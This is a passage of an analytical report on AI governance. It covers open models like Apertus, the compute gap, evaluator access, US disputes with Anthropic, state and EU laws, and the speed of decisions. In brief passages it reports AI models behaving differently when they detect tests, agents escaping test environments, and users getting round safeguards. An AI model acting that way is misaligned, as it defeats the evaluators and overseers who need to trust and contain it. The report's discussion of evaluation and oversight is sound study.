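| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 69.8 | 61.4 | 77.8 |

Google's Gemma 4 has less than half as many parameters as the larger Apertus model and beats it on all four tests, including the one about Switzerland. Gemma is not a frontier model either, since Google does not openly release its strongest models. The smaller Apertus, with 8 billion parameters, does better against models of its own size, and follows instructions more reliably than any of the others that Xu and colleagues tested.

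Some of the model's users blame openness for the gap. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, says in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) that a truly open model has to do without some data, and that this affects performance. The Swiss team left out restrictively licensed material and web pages whose owners had opted out of AI training, including pages copied before the opt-out. But openness can't fully explain the gap, because OLMo, a fully open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, does much better at mathematics and programming with fewer than half as many parameters.

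Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in a statement from CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Apertus has had some success by its own standard. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a newsroom in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Ibrahim reports over four million downloads and at least 70 known deployments. However, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus for answering residents' questions has not yet used it for clients. An engineer at Artificialy, a company that builds on Apertus, thought the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release.

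Apertus gives public bodies a model they can run themselves and researchers a model whose workings they can inspect, but it gives Switzerland very little influence over what OpenAI builds next.

### How large the compute gap is

Klyman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies had over 1,000 times as much computing power as universities. People still repeat that figure, but it describes the situation when Princeton had just announced that it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the best available. In the same week, Meta announced that it would buy 350,000, nearly 1,200 times as many. Harvard had bought 384 and the University of Texas at Austin planned to buy 600, which put all three universities among the best-equipped in the world.

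The companies have since grown much larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, up from 100,000 two years earlier. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million. These estimates are rough, and OpenAI's is based mainly on how much electricity its data centres can draw.

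The gap depends heavily on which public computer one chooses. OpenAI's total is almost 5,700 times Princeton's purchase, although Princeton may have bought more chips since. Alps, the Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus, has 10,752 chips of the same generation as the H100, and OpenAI's total is about 160 times that. Sharing one large machine among a country's universities therefore closes far more of the gap than buying a few hundred chips for each campus.

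Sharing also has drawbacks. Xu and colleagues report that for about two weeks in the middle of the project, another team needed all of Alps, so the Apertus team had to train their model at night and at weekends.

Most academics have far less computing power than Alps provides. Klyman and colleagues report that those with any access to chips usually have between one and eight. The figure comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. The sample is small and now two years old, but the same paper shows that skill can make up for some of the shortage. It describes how to train Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on four chips in 18 days. The original developers used 64 chips for three days, so the new method needs a little over a third of the total chip time. This makes training a small model feasible for a doctoral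 student, though a model of this size is far too small to show many of the abilities that worry people about frontier AI.

Universities and governments can rent chips instead of owning them, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, so compute is available to anyone with enough money. Repeating the main Apertus training run would take about six million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, it would cost $15 million, which many governments could find easily and a few universities could raise.

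OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. No university can afford that, so universities can't build frontier AI alone. The US government can afford it, since $50 billion is less than 1% of what it spends in a year, but it has so far chosen not to build frontier AI. Waiting could make doing so more expensive, because chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026 as companies competed for chips.

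### What outsiders can learn from different kinds of access

Anyone with an account can examine a model through its public interface. Researchers can send it thousands of questions, vary the wording and record the answers. This is enough to show that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in one language than in another, or that a certain trick gets round its safety rules, but it is much less useful for finding out why. Researchers can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter. The company can also close an account that sends too many suspicious questions, or change the model without warning, which makes the experiment impossible to repeat. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

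Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through a programming interface (API), which lets researchers automate their questions but not examine the models' inner workings.

Open weights let researchers run a model on their own computers, keep an unchanged copy and read the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, which a chat window doesn't show. Xu and colleagues describe several studies of Apertus that relied on this kind of access. One used a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when Apertus was making things up. The probe had worked on another model but failed on Apertus, and researchers traced the failure to internal values that grew about a hundredfold in the deeper layers. After they corrected for this, the probe ranked an invented statement as more suspicious than a sound one about 90% of the time.

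Researchers with the weights can also test what a model can do without its safeguards. Before releasing Apertus 1.5, the Swiss team made copies of the model and removed their tendency to refuse requests. They tested whether these copies would help with weapons and other serious harms, and gave outside evaluators access to them. This was a sensible precaution for an open model, because anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals too.

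Weights alone don't reveal how a developer made the model. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 came without their training code, and only four came with fully open-source code. Without the code and data, outsiders can study the finished model but can't repeat its training or check the developer's account of it. Apertus also comes with copies saved during training, so researchers can look for when an unwanted behaviour first appeared. But the leading companies don't release the weights of their best models, and what researchers learn from Apertus may not hold for Claude.

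The fullest access is roughly what an employee has. Evaluators inside a company can test unreleased models, read internal records of failures, and ask staff how they supervise their AI agents. This access is particularly important when companies use AI for their own research, because a model could cause harm before anyone outside knows it exists. But the company decides which evaluators to admit and may have a say in what they publish.

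### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit evaluation group, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

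OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A request for delay could matter more than a redaction, because a report on a dangerous model that appears a month after the model's release can no longer affect the decision to release it. The effect will depend largely on how often OpenAI asks for delays and whether evaluators feel able to refuse. The comparison with banks is also limited, since a bank can't send its examiners away, while these evaluators need OpenAI's permission to do their work.

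Close access has already changed at least one assessment. Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on October 20, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

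This reason for agreeing may not last, because models keep getting more capable. METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A professor with only the published report would probably have judged that monitoring too favourably. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders see more than companies publish. It also shows that an evaluator can be blunt about the company that invited it, although a single review of a company that volunteered can't show how a less willing one would behave.

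Independent non-profits currently do more of this work than universities or governments. Academics could do some of it, but few can easily take on months of confidential work that a company can ask them to delay publishing. METR can compare the two companies because it works in both, but this means relying heavily on one small organisation's judgement.

### What governments pay for

Government examiners can also get close access to frontier models if they have the staff to use it. Britain's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Companies let it test leading models before release. Beyond this budget, it has priority use of public computers from a programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

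AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, has roughly $15 million this year, of which $10 million came from Congress, according to Transformer. The rest is half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. It can also spend up to twice as much per person, which helps it recruit people who could work at OpenAI.

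CAISI is small beside the companies it examines. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $185 million a day, or $7.7 million an hour, so the company takes in the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget in just under two hours.

Despite its revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. CAISI doesn't need to match that revenue in any case, because testing a model costs far less than training one. AISI's better record of finding vulnerabilities suggests that a few tens of millions more would make a real difference to CAISI, although money alone wouldn't oblige anyone to listen to it.

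The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models that they couldn't otherwise afford. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. According to NSF, the pilot has since supported over 800 research projects. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead a permanent operations centre for NAIRR, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

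NSF offered at most $35 million for the new centre, in an award that can last up to five years. *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the agency's call for applications, rules out using the money to buy or run the computers that researchers will use. The award, which averages at most $7 million a year over a full five-year term, will pay for such things as a website, training and coordination. The compute has to come from federal agencies and from companies that donate it.

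Sharing resources that agencies and companies already have is an inexpensive way to help hundreds of research teams. It won't produce an American equivalent of Apertus, because no single project is likely to get thousands of donated chips for three months. NAIRR also covers every field that uses AI, and only one of its four goals mentions making AI more secure and easier to understand. Some of the work it supports, such as research on proteins, is valuable but has little to do with steering companies like OpenAI.

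Comparisons of public and private spending can exaggerate the gap. Klyman and colleagues compare more than $340 billion of investment by the AI industry in 2021 with $1.5 billion of US government money for academic AI research, a ratio of over 225 to one. But the first figure is global and the second covers only one country's grants to universities, so a fairer comparison would show a smaller, though still very large, gap. Klyman and colleagues' Swiss example may be more useful to a government with limited funds, because Switzerland concentrated its spending on a single large computer that academics can use.

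### Where the researchers go

In 2011, new AI PhDs in North America were equally likely to go into industry or academia. Klyman and colleagues report that nearly 70% were going into industry by 2020. The share had fallen to about 63% by 2024.

Pay partly explains why AI researchers leave universities for companies. Klyman and colleagues give average earnings of $113,000 for an American computer science professor and $335,000 for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta. The gap is probably smaller for the AI professors whom companies most want to hire, since universities pay them more than the average. Computing power matters too. Some experiments are possible only inside a company, so a university that raised salaries could still lose people who want to work on the largest models.

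Governments can recruit experienced people from companies and universities even if few new graduates apply. AISI's chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The United States may find such recruitment harder than it used to. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. This is a problem for American companies, universities and CAISI, but a company can open an office in London or Zurich more easily than a federal agency can.

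Each sector's share of AI safety research is harder to measure, because companies don't publish all their work and people disagree about what counts as safety. Universities write most published AI papers, but their share of safety papers may be different. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, from five leading companies and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as research on safety and reliability.

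The subjects of the companies' papers may be more informative than the number. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research was increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, with less attention to problems such as bias in systems that people were already using. They also found large gaps in areas such as health care and finance. Universities are well placed to fill these gaps because they have medical schools, economists and links to hospitals, and studying how doctors use a chatbot doesn't require huge amounts of computing power. But researchers need records of how people use the chatbot and what goes wrong, and the companies hold most of those.

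## The power to make AI developers comply

METR can examine Anthropic from the inside only because Anthropic lets it. A government can punish a developer that refuses its demands, but how much it can demand depends on which law it uses. In 2026, US officials relied mostly on laws that Congress had passed for other purposes. Universities and other companies can also pressure a developer, mainly by refusing to work with it.

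| | What it can require of a frontier developer | Legal authority | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department | Accept its contract terms, if the developer wants its business | Procurement law, including two laws on supply-chain risk | Loss of contracts and exclusion from other firms' defence work |
| US Commerce Department | Get a licence before exporting controlled technology | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Civil and criminal penalties |
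| California and New York | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| European Commission | Supply documents, submit to testing, reduce serious risks, and withdraw a model from the EU if ordered to | AI Act | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Research university | Follow its research rules in joint projects | Its own rules and agreements | End of the collaboration |
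| Another AI company | Respect the terms on which it supplies a product | Contract law | Loss of access, or a lawsuit |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them included bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It thought Claude was too unreliable to run autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible.

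On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two threats he made, which are hard to reconcile. One was to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of government work as a danger to national security. The other was to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude, on the grounds that national security depended on the model.

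Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The formal designation followed in early March and rested on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The first law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems if an adversary might sabotage them. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that Hegseth had gone far beyond this law and that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but ruled that the law gave Hegseth no power over other agencies, or over contractors' business unrelated to those systems.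 A day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official had also emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal, which weakened the government's case.

An appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the second designation on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the military considered authorised, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. CCIA, a technology industry group, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

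On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

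Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that the military can't rely on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll department, as Hegseth's announcement would have done.

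The pressure didn't get the Pentagon the terms it wanted. Anthropic kept both restrictions. Its revenue also kept growing, although it had warned the courts of cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

### The June executive order

On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack computers. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose.

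Some press reports described this as a 30-day review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, and that the order doesn't limit how long everyone else must wait after that. Officials had reportedly planned on 90 days, which the industry resisted.

The order expressly rules out using this part of it to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also cites no statute that would have allowed one.

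### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against its use for hacking. On June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever that person was. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Foreign persons include people who are neither US citizens nor lawful residents, and organisations incorporated abroad. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence covering a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in its San Francisco office, but not an American using Fable in Ohio.

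The letter didn't ban the models inside the United States. But Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

Reuters reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies testing Fable had found a way round its safeguards that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

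Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. According to the company, it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence, so outsiders had no good way to tell who was right.

His legal authority was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. The law firm knew of no precedent for requiring licences worldwide under rules aimed at military intelligence in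 particular countries.

Someone who asks Fable a question sees the answer but not the model's weights. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign developers who ask a model enough questions can copy its abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. People can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its executable version, but the export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

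On June 26 Lutnick let selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the company had agreed to security commitments.

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. It dropped the case once the controls ended, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes. The suit therefore never settled whether Commerce had the power it claimed, and the department could try the same thing again.

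### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked it not to. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The voluntary framework came next. An official confirmed on August 3 that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had not published it by October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it barred companies from sharing those models with foreign governments. The second question is important to Britain's AISI, which depends on American companies for early access to their models.

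Conner also calls these events a licensing system in all but name in a paper for the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that no single step creates such a system, but together the steps let the president set the standards for new models, decide who gets them early and choose when the public can have them. OpenAI had seen the government force Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier, so the government's request, though polite, carried an obvious threat.

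The framework can also be read as voluntary, as the order calls it. OpenAI could lawfully have refused, and it described the limited preview as a short-term step while it worked out a repeatable process with officials. The export controls were a response to one reported danger, and they ended when Anthropic dealt with it to the government's satisfaction. Before the controls, an article in Just Security suggested that large developers might have their own reasons to join, because a partnership with the White House makes them look responsible and may help to keep smaller competitors out. The same article predicted that courts would quickly block any compulsory scheme without a basis in statute, but the controls on Anthropic ended before a court could block them.

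In law, a licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. Anthropic needed one for 18 days to serve foreign users. OpenAI never needed one, but it still changed its plans and waited for an approval that no statute required. The Center for American Progress is right about the effect in June and July, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether companies still wait for approval in the same way.

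The informal arrangement is worse than a formal licence in one respect, because a licensing law would normally set out the criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Anthropic complained that the June controls followed no such process.

Several senators have written to the administration asking about the framework, and members of Congress have introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress describes as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department control remote access to technology covered by the export rules. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators don't think the department already has that power.

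### Three state laws

American states have clearer powers over AI companies but smaller penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not retaliate against employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

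New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. Neither California nor New York requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million in both California and New York. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or roughly $1 million every eight minutes. If a company avoided losing $100 million in sales by hiding an incident, it would be much better off even if it were certain to be caught.

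Small fines can still work when obeying the law is cheap. Publishing a document costs a company like OpenAI almost nothing, and publishing a false one could lead to lawsuits from customers or investors that cost far more than the fine. Small fines are least likely to work when an honest report would delay an important product, which is also when the law would do the most good.

SB 53 may also exclude some important models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. According to Kaplan, most of the 2026 Claude models fall below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Unless California counts the operations differently, Anthropic could release these models without publishing the report that the law requires for each new frontier model.

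### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is only about 1.5 times what the Swiss universities used to train Apertus. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

The European Commission can demand a developer's documents and test the model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The California and New York laws give officials no comparable power, and the nearest federal equivalent has been Lutnick's disputed letter.

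The fines are larger too. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would have $68 billion of revenue in a year, and a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. An actual fine would depend on the previous year's revenue, which could be much lower for a company growing this fast. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026.

The law had some effect before then. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code of Practice in 2025, presumably in part because signing gave them an accepted way to show that they were complying. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the Act and show in its own way that it does.

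### What universities can withhold

Universities' formal power is strongest over their own researchers. In the United States, an ethics board generally has to approve federally funded research on human subjects before it starts. A company that trains a model with its own money doesn't need this approval, so the boards oversee AI developers' work mostly when it is part of a joint study with a university.

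Some ethics boards have little power over researchers even at their own university. In an experiment that became public in 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum, without telling its members, to see whether the comments changed people's minds. An ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible, but its advice wasn't binding. The researchers dropped their plan to publish the results only after the forum's moderators protested, and the university promised stricter reviews.

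Academic conferences' rules also apply to company researchers who submit papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring authors to discuss the possible harms of their work. This changed what researchers wrote, but its effect on what their employers built is less clear. A company that dislikes a conference's rules can also publish on its own website, as OpenAI increasingly does.

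Refusing to collaborate has worked at least once, against another university. In 2018 more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, after it opened a laboratory with an arms manufacturer. They called it off within days, when KAIST's president promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. But a university depends on visitors and joint projects far more than Anthropic or Google does. Hiring gives universities even less leverage, because companies can outbid them for most of the people they both want.

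Academics have had more influence on developers by advising legislators. After vetoing a stricter AI bill in 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, to suggest a better approach. In their 2025 report, they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 includes all three. Companies now have to follow these recommendations, but only because the legislature made them law.

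Expert opinion doesn't always win in court. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein and 149 former judges were among the many who filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, but two of the three judges hearing it sided with the Pentagon.

### What companies can refuse

A company's terms of use have little effect if it can't enforce them. Anthropic set two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of its models but had no technical way to enforce them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company couldn't see the military's prompts, and couldn't change a model or shut it down once the military had it.

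Restrictions built into a product are harder to ignore. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A company that runs the service on its own computers can also cut a customer off. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

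Refusing a contract does little if a rival will take it. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. Anthropic kept its product out of uses it objected to, but its refusal alone couldn't stop the Pentagon from pursuing those uses with another company's product.

Withholding a model gives a developer more influence when nobody else has one like it. Less than two months after Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and the NSA and NASA had reportedly begun to use it. The Center for American Progress traces the June executive order to Mythos. Anthropic did more to change federal policy by announcing Mythos and keeping it from the public than by refusing the Pentagon's terms, although the change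 soon led to controls on its own products.

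## Speed of decision

The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it. The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act, and some of the Act's main rules still don't apply. Governments can therefore take days or years to act, so the common ranking of companies as fast, governments as slow and universities as slowest is at best incomplete.

The ranking is based on the pacing problem. Legislators can spend years agreeing on rules for a technology, and by then developers are selling a different one. Leung thought companies avoided this problem because they see new results as they arrive.

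Some rules become outdated much faster than others. A duty to report a serious incident within 15 days makes sense whatever a model can do, but California's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations depends on a technical detail. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below that threshold.

### How long decisions take

One way to measure the pacing problem is to count how many generations of a leading model appear during a decision. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, Claude 2 in July 2023, Claude 3 in March 2024, Claude 4 in May 2025 and Fable 5, which began the fifth generation, in June 2026. That is about one generation every ten months, leaving out smaller updates.

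The table also includes the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where academics review one another's papers.

| Who decides | Decision | First step | Effect | Time | New Claude generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act enters into force | April 21, 2021 | August 1, 2024 | 3 years 3 months | 3 |
| European Union | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | April 21, 2021 | Due December 2, 2027 | 6 years 7 months | 5 so far |
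| European Union | Law postponing those rules | November 19, 2025 | July 27, 2026 | 8 months | 1 |
| US Commerce Department | Export controls on Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 (its release) | June 12, 2026 | 3 days | 0 |
| US National Science Foundation | NAIRR operations centre, run by universities | September 2025 | September 2026 | 1 year | 1 |
| Academic reviewers | Acceptance of a STOC paper | November 2, 2026 | Due February 1, 2027 | 3 months | 0 so far |
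| Doctoral student and supervisor | A typical four-year project | October 2022 | October 2026 | 4 years | 5 |
| Google | Release of four models | About the start of October 2026 | November 18, 2026 | 7 weeks | 0 |
| Anthropic | Opening a Mythos-class model to the public | April 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 2 months | 1 |
| Google | Release of AlexNet's code, with a museum | 2020 | March 2025 | 5 years | 3 |

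The figure of four Google models in seven weeks comes from *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. It makes Google look faster than it is, because Google must have started developing the models well before October. Counting from the first draft also makes the EU look a little faster than it was, since national leaders had asked for a clear definition of high-risk AI six months earlier, in October 2020.

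Even so, the table doesn't support a simple ranking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick needed only a letter to restrict Fable, and Anthropic's managers could release it without asking a legislature. Decisions take longer when several parties, including companies, have to agree. AI companies still have no binding agreement to slow down, eight years after Leung hoped they would solve such problems. The pacing problem also affects companies to some extent. OpenAI had to pause training in September because its agents had become better at escaping test environments than its staff were at containing them.

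### The EU AI Act's long timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its draft had no specific duties for general-purpose models. National governments agreed on their position on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared. The governments and the European Parliament reached a deal a year later, after three days of what the Council of the EU's *Timeline* calls "marathon" talks. The deal added rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025.

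If the EU had finished its AI law in 18 months instead of three years, the law would have barely covered the systems that now worry people most. The delay helped by luck, which doesn't justify it, but it shows that early rules can miss their target as badly as late ones.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay them until technical standards and other support were ready. This is reasonable, because a company can't easily show that its software is accurate enough if nobody has agreed how to measure accuracy. But it also means the EU had set a deadline that it couldn't prepare for in time.

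Legislators then moved quickly. They wanted to adopt the delay before the original rules were due to take effect, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, and the delay entered into force six days before that date. Rules for AI built into products such as lifts and toys will now apply in August 2028, more than seven years after the first proposal.

The EU can evidently amend an AI law much faster than it can write one. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns businesses not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause. It also bans the use of AI to create sexual images of people without their consent, and it cut the extra time developers had to make AI-generated content identifiable from six months to three.

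### What the delays protect

The speed of the postponement weakened the consultation on it. Three EU bodies gave formal opinions. One of them, the Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities, delivered its opinion on May 7, 2026, according to a note from the Council of the EU. Negotiators reached their deal the same day, so the opinion can hardly have influenced it. Consultation lets people affected by a law point out mistakes, but this helps only if legislators still have time to correct them.

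Votes in both the European Parliament and the Council slow lawmaking further, but they mean that directly elected members and national governments must both accept the law before companies have to obey it.

Courts protect people from officials who exceed their powers, and they can issue temporary orders quickly. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic within a month, although she didn't issue her final ruling until late August. But Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech never got a ruling on the export controls, because Lutnick lifted them a week after it sued. An official can therefore issue a short emergency order and withdraw it before a judge decides whether it was legal.

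Grant competitions take time so that rival applicants for public money get a fair hearing. The NAIRR centre took a year to set up, but the delay did less harm than it might have because the pilot kept running. When NSF invited applications for the centre, it said the pilot had connected over 400 research teams with computers and data. By the time NSF announced the centre, the pilot had supported over 800 projects.

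Peer review protects readers from errors. STOC's reviewers have three months, and ITCS, a smaller theory conference, took papers on September 4 and planned to notify authors in November. Both review processes are faster than any of the legislation in the table. Review also delays the use of new ideas less than it once did, because many computer scientists post their papers online before review.

A doctorate is slow because part of its purpose is to train the student. A thesis on the weaknesses of Claude 2 would be out of date long before its author finished, but a thesis on how to find such weaknesses in any model might still be useful. This makes universities a good place to develop methods that will outlast a particular product, but too slow for urgent judgements about it.

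### Quick rules at STOC

In 2026 STOC's organisers expected a flood of papers written with AI. They worried that people could now make progress on important open problems without understanding them, and would be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, had already risen to 60,000 for 2027, from 20,000 the year before.

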